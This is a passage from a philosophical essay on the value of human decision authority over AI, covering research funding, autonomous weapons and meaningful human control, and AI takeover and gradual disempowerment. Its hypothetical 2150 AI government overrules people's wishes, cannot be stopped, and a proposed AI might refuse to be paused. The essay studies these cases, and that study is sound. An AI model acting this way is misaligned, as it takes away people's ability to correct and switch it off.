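Consent often can't provide legitimacy, because people have no way to opt out. A defendant, for instance, can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. We also can't expect everyone to accept the same reasons, since reasonable people disagree about questions such as how many harmless defendants a court should detain to prevent one serious crime. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorization, because voters and their representatives needn't settle technical details. Legislatures already forbid discrimination in insurance and decide who may sell it, while insurers set the premiums. A parliament could similarly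 decide what an AI may do with the power grid and leave the engineering to experts.

But Stone and Mittelstadt base this proposal on equal influence, following Kolodny, so it gives only indirect support to an interest in deciding. Lazar gives more direct support. He thinks that power raises objections from individual freedom, social equality and collective self-determination, even when people use it for good ends. Equality requires that everyone have the same opportunity to shape the terms on which they live together, while self-determination requires that enough people actually shape them. An AI that nobody controlled might leave citizens equal to one another, but they would not be governing themselves. Lazar allows that good results might outweigh this objection, but he thinks that fully answering it would take proper authority as well as good ends and fair procedures.

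### Who chooses what scientists study

Comparing science to elections makes science look more democratic than it is, because citizens can vote but hardly ever have a say in research. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from the people affected. If an AI replaced a panel that awards grants for cancer research, most patients would lose no say in the decisions, because they never had any. An AI that consulted all of them might even give them more influence than they have now.

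Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that collects people's preferences and proposes research plans. They think the current lack of public input is a reason to include more people in deliberation. They would give institutions and affected communities authority over the goals and uses of research, and researchers authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. The two kinds of authority overlap, because how much evidence is enough can depend on how serious a mistake would be. People could leave many routine choices to AI, as long as they set the standards for judging its proposals, could state their reasons for adopting a proposal and had real power to reject it.

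Some of these safeguards serve goods other than collective self-determination. Requiring a named researcher to answer for each question secures accountability. Publicly governed AI models would protect equality by stopping a few companies from steering science through the tools they sell. Only the power to reject a proposal *even when it is better* clearly has to be justified by an interest in collective self-determination.

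Heidari and Mohseni defend that interest even when delegating research entirely to an AI would save many lives. In that case, they would let a community decide democratically to go without understanding the results for a while, but not to give up control over the direction of research. Keeping the final say need not do any harm, since people can still adopt whatever the AI proposes. But if they turn down a better plan, the harm falls on those whose diseases go unstudied, and there may be too few of them ever to win a vote.

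## A weapon that selects its own targets

People whose diseases go unstudied can at least vote, but people who live where a foreign army is fighting have no vote on how it fights, although its decisions may kill them. Autonomous weapons may now make some of those decisions. Once a person has activated them, they select and attack targets by themselves. Such a weapon compares what its sensors detect with a description of its targets. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when.

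The demand for meaningful human control comes from the debate about these weapons. Wood (2026) traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who in 2013 urged the British government to insist on "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Many states took up the idea. The experts who advise the United Nations talks now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older one too political.

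The talks take place under a 1980 treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Seven countries had proposed negotiating rules straight away, but any single member can block an agreement, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) notes. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected even to "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). As of December 2026, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but the treaty has no rules specifically about them.

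Many objections to weapons that select their own targets are about mistakes, such as attacks on civilians. But Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm determine who lives and dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". If she is right, people need control over weapons for some reason other than accuracy.

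### Control without a decision

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to say what such control requires. They start from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, whatever leads a person to act must be able to respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone whose phobia stops him from going outside to help an injured neighbour fails the first test, and someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions on a whole system of people and machines:

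- *Tracking.* The system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts. Getting the right result isn't enough, because the system must also be such that it would have acted differently if the reasons or facts had been different. A program that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition even if it classifies every test photo correctly, since it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.
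- *Tracing.* At least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold her responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but doesn't know the limits. Then nobody meets the condition.

Both conditions can hold when nobody decides on an individual attack. Suppose a colonel wants to destroy the enemy tanks in one square of her map. She launches a weapon that will search the square for one night. It recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, but it can't tell them from bulldozers, so she keeps it away from the only building site. It holds its fire if it detects civilians near a vehicle, a crew surrendering or a ceasefire signal from headquarters, and it does all this as reliably as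 a good human gunner. At three in the morning, while the colonel is asleep, it destroys a tank that nobody chose.

The weapon meets the tracking condition, because it would not have fired if the vehicle had been a bus or the crew had surrendered. The colonel meets the tracing condition, because she knows about the bulldozers and knows that she must answer for the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can have morally relevant control at a distance, through technology, and they reject the view that a person must start each attack shortly before it happens. But in 2018 they doubted that existing weapons could meet the tracking condition on a real battlefield, or that commanders had the training to meet the tracing condition.

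Their account also doesn't give the colonel the final say, because the reasons that a system tracks may be those of legislators or designers. If she ordered an attack on a school and the weapon didn't carry it out because it was built to follow the laws of war, it could still be under meaningful human control. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can also meet both conditions, since the weapon tracks her bad reasons and she is responsible for the result. Meaningful human control in this sense is therefore different from decision authority. It resembles Sen's indirect liberty, which doesn't require direct control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that it matters for avoiding unreasonable risks and keeping someone responsible, and neither reason depends on anyone having an interest in deciding.

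### Extending a person's will or replacing it

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict for machines. He sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit. A colleague then visits who will fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat can't respond to that reason for raising the temperature, but it is still under Wood's control. If he forgets to turn it up, the failure is his. Similarly, a man who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls the rifle and is using it with criminal negligence.

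He also thinks Article 36 asked for too much when it demanded control over *individual* attacks. Anti-missile systems often have to react without waiting for a person, and a gunner who fires long-range artillery can't call the shell back. A rule that prohibited these weapons would amount to a ban, even if it were presented as a requirement for control.

Wood considers a weapon to be under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will. The user must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and can then narrow the possible results by choosing the place, the time and the description of the targets. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. The colonel is in the policy loop for D-14, and Wood thinks that is enough for meaningful control.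 In his view, if the weapon hits a bulldozer, she took a known risk and was unlucky, like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that the enemy is firing from.

Other systems, which Wood calls "will-offloading," lead people to hand their will over to a machine. His main example is software that recommends targets. Suppose a lieutenant has to approve every strike the software proposes. He is in the firing loop, but if he trusts the software more than himself and approves whatever it suggests, Wood would say that he isn't meaningfully controlling anything, and so has less control than the colonel does even while she is asleep.

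One might object that the lieutenant's superiors chose the program and its settings, so it extends *their* will as the weapon extends the colonel's. Wood replies that the colonel had to think through the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's limits in advance, whereas the lieutenant sees the machine's answer before he has thought about the question himself. This difference is real but not fundamental, because the colonel may have picked D-14 on a program's recommendation, and a lieutenant with enough time and training might examine each proposal carefully. Wood accepts that, with good design and training, a recommendation system can extend its user's judgment.

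The distinction also doesn't depend on who has the authority to decide. The lieutenant has that authority, since the strike goes ahead only if he approves it, but he has stopped using his own judgment. Wood fears that this will lead to grave mistakes, a concern that would matter less if the program were as accurate as a careful officer. Wood also thinks that people who defer in this way stop acting as moral agents, and that would be true however accurate the program was.

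### What people want control for

In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that people can control AI in various ways, and that military policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. Which kind of control makes sense depends on its purpose. People may want control for the sake of safety, responsibility, dignity, democratic consent or public trust, and some of these reasons would weaken more than others if the weapon were as accurate as a human.

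Safety seems to drop out at once, but equal accuracy doesn't make a human check useless. Suppose that a gunner and a weapon each mistake 5 in 100 civilian vehicles for tanks, and that their mistakes are independent. If the weapon may fire only when both of them identify a tank, the chance of attacking a given civilian vehicle falls from 0.05 to

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or from one in 20 to one in 400. The price is that they let more tanks escape. If each misses 5 tanks in 100, together they miss almost 10. This is a good reason for a human check, but a second machine with different sensors might serve just as well, so it isn't a reason for a human to decide.

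Even a weapon as accurate as a gunner will sometimes kill the wrong people, so responsibility still matters. Hinds points out that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, and that the commander remains responsible. But the colonel can answer for what happens in D-14 without choosing each tank. A law could even make a weapon's owner pay for all the damage it does, however little control the owner had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise. So a state that wants to punish someone for unlawful attacks has to give that person enough control to make the punishment fair. This is a reason to give a commander effective control, but it depends on the need to hold someone responsible and would apply even if she had no interest of her own in deciding.

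The purpose Hinds seems to have in mind is dignity, which survives the comparison if Susienka's argument about sentencing also applies to killing. Dignity also requires a person to make the final decision on each attack more clearly than the other purposes do. But it concerns what an attacker owes the people it targets, and does not give the attacker an interest in deciding.

Human control can also let people consent to what a system does, or challenge it. This purpose also remains when a system becomes more accurate, because accuracy doesn't give it anyone's consent. It suits a parole system better than a weapon, because a prisoner can contest a risk score but a person targeted by a missile has no way to appeal. In war, the people who could give or refuse consent beforehand are mainly the citizens of the state that uses the weapon.

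Finally, a government may want a person in charge because the public trusts a system more when it seems to be under human control. Passengers might want a safety driver in a self-driving bus even if she makes it no safer. If the system and a person are equally accurate, this reason applies only while the public distrusts the system. It also requires only the appearance of control, so a lieutenant who approved every target the weapon selected would satisfy it.

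### When no option is best

The equal-accuracy comparison assumes that some decisions are right. Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that reasons often fail to single out a best option, and that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions don't allow for this.

Kozlovski's example is a mutiny. Soldiers rebel over unpaid wages, poor conditions or an extended term of service. Commanders have ended some mutinies by negotiating and others with harsh punishments, even executions. The officer in charge has to consider what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Engineers could give each of these considerations a numerical weight and have a program calculate the ideal response. Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd. Several responses are reasonable, and no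 calculation can show that one of them is best, even with more information or computing power.

Kozlovski follows Raz in denying that the reasonable responses must be equally good. In Raz's example, a person must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and neither is better. Philosophers often test whether two options are equal by slightly improving one. If the two careers were equal, an extra £100 a year for lawyers would make law the better choice. Most people who were torn before would still be torn, so the careers weren't equal. Raz calls such options incommensurate.

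This is a problem for tracking, because a system can't follow the balance of reasons if they don't favour any option. It also makes it harder for someone to answer for the result. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another when the reasons don't settle who should have it. The doctor can mention the first patient's age, but other considerations favour the second, so she can't explain why the program chose as it did.

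Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies and leaves their development to future research. Designers could make the system flag such cases for a person to decide, though this would make the system less useful if the cases were common. They could also pick one precise way of weighing the reasons, knowing that others would have been just as legitimate. Or they could draw on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that people in this situation can create a new reason for an option by committing themselves to it, as the clarinettist does when her commitment makes music the right career for her.

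If no option is best, letting a person decide doesn't reduce accuracy, so even a slight value in deciding would justify it. But this doesn't show that deciding has any value. A coin flip between the reasonable responses to the mutiny would be as accurate as the officer's choice. Preferring the officer requires a further reason, such as Chang's idea of commitment or the need for someone to explain the choice to the soldiers.

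Chang's idea works best for decisions about one's own life. A machine that chose the clarinet for someone wouldn't have committed her to music, even if it had correctly predicted her choice. The mutiny is different because the officer's decision affects other people. If he commits himself to strict discipline, this may give him a reason to prefer an execution, but it doesn't give the mutineers a reason to accept one.

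People have authority over their own affairs even when one option is best. The homeowner who wants a white kitchen may insist on it even if grey would be better, and the singer may refuse the treatment that would suit her best. If their authority lapsed whenever there was a best option, whoever could identify that option would be entitled to overrule them. Decisions that harm outsiders are different. If a night attack on D-14 would achieve just as much, the colonel can't justify attacking in the afternoon, when farmers are out on their tractors, by saying that the timing was hers to choose. As far as the farmers are concerned, she has discretion at most where the reasons leave several options open.

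Even there, a person need not make each decision at the time. Suppose one lawful plan puts the colonel's soldiers at more risk, another puts the farmers at more risk, and the reasons don't settle how to weigh one risk against the other. Her government could set a rule for such cases in advance, and a machine could apply it. People would then have made the open choice in the policy loop.

### Authority over the people targeted

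A colonel has decision authority over her own soldiers. If she orders them to attack from the north, they ought to do so, even if attacking from the south would have been slightly better. She has no such authority over the people in D-14, who aren't obliged to do anything just because she decided on it. At most she is permitted to use force against some of them, like the man with the smoky neighbours in Owens's example. Promises can't give her this authority, since a promise gives the promisee no authority over third parties. So a case for human control that rests on decision authority has very little bearing on the relationship between an army and the people it kills.

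The colonel's own interest in deciding also carries little weight. The formula for keeping a decision must be wrong here, because it implies that if she and the weapon are equally accurate, any value she places on deciding is enough reason for her to keep the decision. If an officer asked to select the targets himself because he likes to make his own decisions, that would be a reason to keep him away from weapons. If, as Scanlon thinks, choosing other people's clothes matters little, people have even less claim to enjoy choosing who dies. Like Raz's guardians and company directors, a commander surely holds her powers for the sake of others.

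She has a good complaint if the army blames her for attacks she couldn't influence. But the army could answer it by letting her set the weapon's limits, or by not holding her responsible. Either would be fair to her without requiring her to choose each target.

The political community has a better claim. An army fights in its citizens' name, and Lazar's idea of collective self-determination suggests that they should have a say in when and how it does so. This holds even if the machine is perfectly accurate, for the same reasons that a referendum matters even when an AI could predict its result. A parliament could give citizens that say by deciding which weapons the army may use, against what kinds of targets and for how long, and by keeping the power to withdraw them. It wouldn't have to require a human decision for each strike, and few citizens take part in those decisions now.

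But a community's right to govern itself covers its own affairs, and the lives of people in another country aren't simply its own affairs. The villagers who opposed the dam took part in the vote they lost, but the farmers in D-14 never had a vote. Telling them that a foreign parliament had carefully debated the weapon that killed their neighbours wouldn't answer their complaint. Self-determination can show that the citizens should control the army, instead of the officers or the company that built the weapon, but it can't justify the army's attacks to the people it attacks.

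The people the weapon might attack have a far greater interest in the result than anyone else, and they also have a small but important interest in authority. The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who has clearly surrendered. By raising his hands, he changes what his enemies are permitted to do to him, so surrendering works much like a normative power. Surrendering is of little use against a weapon that can't recognise it, which is a reason to prohibit such weapons. But an autonomous weapon that recognises surrender as reliably as human soldiers do, and holds its fire, leaves his authority intact.

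The people targeted might have a further interest in having a human decide whether to kill them, as Hinds's objection suggests. If human control is based on that interest, it exists for their sake, but they also bear any added risk of being killed. Suppose human gunners would hit 5 in 100 of the civilian vehicles they came across in D-14, and the weapon would hit 2. A farmer might think it degrading to be killed because of an algorithm's calculation and still prefer the weapon, because it is less likely to kill him. Susienka would let a defendant choose an AI judge, but an army has no practical way to ask the farmers which they would prefer before it attacks.

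## Humanity and an AI that would govern it well

In one possible future, everybody lives with the decisions of AI systems, as the farmers in D-14 lived with those of a foreign army, and most people are glad of it. Suppose that by 2150 these systems have ended war and extreme poverty and can cure most diseases. They decide how much energy the world uses and where new cities go. People still choose their jobs, friends and religions, and they run their own choirs and football clubs. The AI government is also slowly cooling the planet to undo the warming of earlier centuries. Most people grew up in the warmer world and come to want the cooling to stop. The AI government listens, correctly explains why stopping would make them worse off, and continues the cooling, which nobody has any means of stopping.

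People who delegate decisions can normally change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their practical influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Depending on AI or handing over decisions for a while isn't enough. The people of 2150 live well, but they meet both conditions.

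### How people could lose their influence

This could happen without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them, and it can't treat them too badly, because soldiers may refuse orders.

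AI could remove that dependence step by step. A firm replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. As more firms do this, less of the economy's income goes to workers, who have received about 60 per cent of it in the United States for over a century. The government then collects more of its taxes from AI profits and has less reason to please voters, much as governments that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens. It could support people who have lost their wages, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Each step may make sense to whoever takes it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants.

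In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines the more familiar story in which AI systems seize power. That story usually starts from what Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so AI systems with goals may try to get a lot of both. Bales points out that people don't automatically lose power when AI systems gain it. A researcher who cures cancer gains power *to* do things, and so do the patients she cures. Only illegitimate power *over* others always comes at someone's expense.

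The story therefore also needs a reason for AI systems to act against people. They might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. But this requires systems that can overpower people yet still have something to gain or fear from them, and it requires force to work better than trade. Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that people need. Bales thinks this is most likely if they have goals with no natural limit, such as making as much money as possible for ever, rather than limited ones, such as advising on one share purchase. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

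Bales also distinguishes three losses people could suffer. They suffer *domination* if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, *incapacitation* if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, and *disenfranchisement* if humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops. The people of 2150 can still build good lives, but they are disenfranchised. He mostly leaves open how bad disenfranchisement would be.

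### Bad results and lost influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* mostly argues from the results of losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions that no longer need people will drift away from what people want, until people can't afford food or even die out. If these results are why losing influence is bad, then influence is a safeguard that the people of 2150 don't need.

A few passages suggest that losing influence is bad in itself. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which people stay rich while AI systems direct nearly all activity towards ends that have nothing to do with people. Even if living standards never fell, they write, this would be "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. But that economy wastes its resources from a human point of view, and the AI government of 2150 doesn't.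 If "potential" means the good things that could happen to people, humanity loses nothing under an AI that brings them about. If it means what people could achieve by their own decisions, Kulveit and colleagues assume that deciding matters without arguing for it.

Kulveit and colleagues are more hesitant about culture. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now produce more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Kulveit and colleagues say a similar future for all human culture is not obviously bad in itself, although it would leave people less able to resist harmful trends. The comparison can't show how bad losing influence is on its own, because these peoples also suffered conquest and lost their land.

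A reader could accept the whole account of how people might lose influence and still think losing it would matter only if the results were bad, or doubt that it will ever happen and still think it would be a loss even in the best case.

### Self-determination and importance

Some of the unease about the world of 2150 may be wounded pride. William D'Alessandro's talk *Artificial Intelligence and Control of Humanity's Future* (2023) is about losing the ability to make significant choices about our own destiny. In it, he set out to separate "genuinely valuable forms of self-determination" from "mere anxieties about the loss of importance".

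Whether a people governs itself is separate from how important it is. Iceland has fewer than half a million people and little effect on world history, but it makes its own laws. If every other country became ten times richer, Iceland would be less important but would govern itself as much as before. A large country whose ministers take secret orders from abroad is important but doesn't govern itself. So it helps to ask whether people have lost control of decisions about their own lives and communities, or only their importance.

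Bales describes a future in which humanity keeps Earth and AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. He counts this as disenfranchisement, since people have no say in most of what happens, but leaves open whether we should call it disempowerment. Humanity would be in much the same position as Iceland, and would mainly lose importance. The cooling, by contrast, changes the world that people live in and have built their lives around.

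It is less clear who the "self" is in humanity's self-determination. As Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* points out, the word "autonomy" originally referred to a city's ability to make its own laws. Humanity has no assembly and has never governed itself as a city can. Nobody decided to have an industrial revolution or to warm the planet. A sceptic might conclude that the AI government took nothing from humanity, because humanity never had control.

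But many countries did govern themselves, and their citizens would lose that. Humanity also has some ability to act together, as when governments agreed in 1987 to cut the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Bales notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from a democracy's. People who had lived under a dictator would lose less, but they would still lose the chance of their country one day governing itself.

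### Whether control is good in itself

Writers on AI usually value control because it keeps people safe. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks whether control is also good in itself. He first shows that control doesn't always bring safety. If a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop and the car obeys at once, it may cause a crash.

He also divides control into several parts. Someone has more control over a thing the better it tracks her values, the better she understands and can monitor it, and the more easily she can intervene, change it or switch it off. The people of 2150 have some control, since their government serves their interests, explains its decisions and could publish all its records, but they have no way to intervene or to switch it off.

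Nyholm thinks the value of control depends on who controls whom or what. Many philosophers value self-control for its own sake, and Martha Nussbaum includes control over one's environment, which covers taking part in politics, among the capabilities that belong to a good life. Controlling another adult, by contrast, is usually bad in itself. If an AI system extends its users' own agency, as a hospital's software might, controlling it could be a form of self-control and therefore good in itself. If the system is a person, or even just represents one, there is something wrong with wanting to control it completely. (Nyholm doubts that robots will really become persons.)

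An AI that governs everyone doesn't fit neatly into either category. If the majority could stop the cooling, they would control the machine and also decide the climate for the minority who want a cooler world. Control over such a government would be self-control only if humanity could act as one agent, which would require fair institutions for deciding together. Nyholm's argument therefore gives some support to collective self-government, but it doesn't support leaving the off switch with a handful of engineers.

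### A master who never would

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a different explanation of what the people of 2150 have lost. On his republican theory, a person is free only if nobody dominates her, and others dominate her to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in her choices. A slave whose kind master lets her do as she likes is still unfree, because he could stop her whenever he wanted. Pettit compares the master to a rider who lets a horse go where it pleases but keeps hold of the reins.

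Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even under a well-meaning superintelligent AI, people could live as they chose only for as long as the AI allowed it, so they would be like the pets of a kind owner. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that some of the people they enslaved were happy and that food and shelter made up for their loss of freedom. The paper replies that nothing can adequately make up for a loss of autonomy. But slavery was also brutal, and owners profited from it, so we can't judge from our revulsion at this defence how bad a lack of freedom is on its own.

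An AI that *reliably* would never turn on people is a harder case. A kind master may lose his temper, fall into debt or leave his slaves to a cruel son, but this AI's motives would never change. Sparrow admits that the case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he holds that the AI would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. To preserve their freedom, it would have to be *unable* to act against their interests, presumably because its design stopped it from ever wanting to. He doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence, or that something with them would be a genuine agent.

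"It could if it wanted to" seems too weak a test for domination. A woman's fellow citizens could enslave her if they all wanted to, and she couldn't stop them, but that doesn't make her a slave now. If the possibility alone were enough, nobody who lived among other people would be free.

Pettit's definition suggests a better test. He thinks power over people is arbitrary unless something forces it to track their interests *as they judge them*, and in later work he emphasises that people must control the power. The AI government fails this test even if it can never become cruel, because it keeps cooling the planet against people's judgment and they can't make it stop. But on this reading, "non-domination" is close to another name for control. This shows that a reliable AI can dominate people, but it doesn't explain why control matters when the AI is right.

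For Pettit, domination also requires an agent with a will, so a volcano that could destroy a town doesn't make the townspeople unfree. If Sparrow is right that an AI with built-in limits might not be an agent, perhaps it couldn't dominate the people of 2150 either, but they still wouldn't govern themselves.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who would have the power to interfere in people's choices and whom nobody could remove from power. It would follow that people should want God not to exist, even if he never intervened. A committed republican could accept that conclusion, but Luck hopes to avoid it. He suggests that people should want "optimal freedom", which is as much freedom as they can have while something is still able to stop them when that is right.

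Luck's main example is a future in which humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy alien civilisations that might threaten its luxuries. An AI that can't act against humanity's interests would let this happen, and Luck thinks it would be clearly better to have an AI that can, and that steps in. He adds that parents need a similar power over their children to care for them, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children. He also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be fit to have such power.

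But the aliens are outsiders, and a right to govern oneself never included a right to destroy others. Luck's example justifies an AI that can prevent atrocities, but not one that overrules people about their own climate for their own good.

Designers might try to avoid the problem by building an AI whose aim is to keep people powerful. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes such an aim and suggests that the AI would probably offer people many options, though not so many as to overwhelm them, and ask them to confirm what they wanted. It might also sometimes refuse to let people pause it, if pausing it would leave them with fewer options. People would then have more choice, but the AI would still have power over them, as the rider in Pettit's example has power over the horse.

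### Giving authority away for good

Suppose that in 2100 every adult in the world voted to let AI systems govern permanently, with no right to change their minds. In *Liberty, Authority, and Responsibility*, a description of his research project, Owens asks whether there are limits to the kinds of authority that people can create by consent, such as whether they can sell themselves into slavery. He doesn't answer there, but he says he will defend an interest in being responsible for one's own acts, which command and coercion threaten.

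In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the principle of freedom can't entitle a person to sell himself into slavery. We let people make their own agreements because we value their freedom, and this agreement would give up all his future freedom in a single act. A slave serves his owner's ends, but the AI government serves people's own interests, so it is more like a guardian whom an adult appoints to manage his affairs and can never dismiss. Mill's argument still applies to that arrangement, though less forcefully, because the adult keeps many smaller freedoms.

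Consent does not seem able to transfer power permanently. A patient who has agreed to an operation can withdraw her consent just before it starts. If the vote of 2100 was an act of consent, it allowed the AI systems to govern only as long as people continued to consent.

A promise is more durable, because only the promisee can cancel it. So it matters to whom humanity made its promise:

- If people promised the AI, it could release them or hold them to their word. But Owens explains promises by the promisee's interest in having authority, and it is doubtful that software has any such interest. If it doesn't, people could no more bind themselves to it than to a calculator.
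- If people promised *one another* to obey the AI, as in the social contract that Thomas Hobbes described, they are the promisees and can release each other. (Hobbes denied this, partly because he thought that subjects had also given the sovereign a right of his own.) Taken strictly, one person who refused could hold billions of others to the agreement. That is so implausible that a promise of this kind must allow for some other way out.

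In either case, most people alive in 2150 were born after the vote. They made no promise, so they don't need anyone to release them from one. Thomas Paine made a similar point in 1791, when he rejected the idea that the English Parliament of 1688 could bind later generations for ever.

Generations do bind their successors with debts, treaties and constitutions, but later generations can usually renegotiate a debt, leave a treaty or amend a constitution. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that would abolish human dignity or democracy, but that rule protects the ability of later Germans to govern themselves, whereas the vote of 2100 took away later generations' ability to do so.

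If this is right, humanity can't permanently give away its authority, even though it can permanently lose effective control. The people of 2150 still have the right to stop the cooling, and continuing it wrongs them, if an AI system or its long-dead builders can wrong anyone. So, like the engineer whose agent ignored her, they may still have everything that the authority interest in Owens's original sense requires. They have lost something that belongs to the wider interest in deciding, and in particular to an interest in deciding *together* how they will live.

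### The case for handing over

Someone has to pay for that interest. Roughly 60 million people die every year. Suppose an AI government would prevent one in twenty of those deaths by finding cures sooner, avoiding wars and running hospitals better. Keeping human government would then cost 3 million lives a year. In a world of 8 billion people, it would raise the average person's risk of dying in a given year by

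3,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000375,

or about one in 2,700. Over 80 years, the extra risk adds up to about 3 per cent.

A healthy adult might accept that risk to live in a world that governs itself. But she can't accept it on behalf of a child with malaria, who would bear far more of it and has no vote. As with the judge and the defendant, some people enjoy the value of deciding while others bear the harm. Many people also have very little say in government now. And death is as permanent as any transfer of authority, so even if humanity could never reverse a decision to hand over control, that isn't automatically a reason to keep it.

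One reply is that people could get most of these benefits by letting AI systems run hospitals and draft peace treaties while keeping the power to overrule them. The case for a *permanent* transfer then depends only on the harm that people would do by overruling the systems. If bad interventions lost 100,000 of the 3 million lives that would otherwise be saved each year, the loss would still be terrible, but it would be a thirtieth of the original 3 million.

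Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this compromise would last. A company or an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and officials may come to need AI systems to explain other AI systems' proposals. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. If they are right, people who start by delegating may end up handing over power permanently without ever having voted to do so.

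Another reply is that nobody could be confident enough in an AI to trust it for ever. If its aims had a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong in any year, the chance that they would go wrong at some point in 1,000 years would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

This is a powerful reason against any permanent transfer in practice. But it is a reason about safety, so it no longer applies if we assume that the AI will always govern well.

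Stipulating that an AI would govern well assumes that "governing well" has a fixed meaning. If the governments of 1700 had handed power to an AI that perfectly followed their values, it might have preserved slavery. A defender of the transfer would say that a good AI would revise its values as people learned more. But people learn what they value partly by arguing over decisions they have to make, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest about elections and research. After a few generations in which no decisions depended on those arguments, people might stop having them, and the AI would have less to learn from.

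The stipulation that people live well can also be questioned. Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that an ethics of AI should make individual and collective participation central to its account of human well-being. On that view, the people of 2150 are healthy, safe and prosperous, but their lives lack one of the things that make a life go well. An estimate of the benefits that counts only deaths and errors leaves this out.

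It is hard to believe that this loss outweighs *any* number of lives, as *When Autonomy Breaks* seems to imply. If the only way to end a famine were to let a relief agency run a country for a year, most people would agree to it. A permanent transfer of power would take away much more autonomy, but it might also save far more people. People would also lose less if they still ran their own towns and schools than if they could decide only which film to watch.

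This suggests letting an AI govern only where many lives are at stake, as in preventing wars and epidemics, and leaving everything else to people. Doing so would secure most of the benefits, and people would keep the decisions in which their mistakes do the least harm. But almost every large decision affects how many people die. If people asked the AI to stop cooling the planet, for example, it could correctly point out that cooling prevents deaths from heat.
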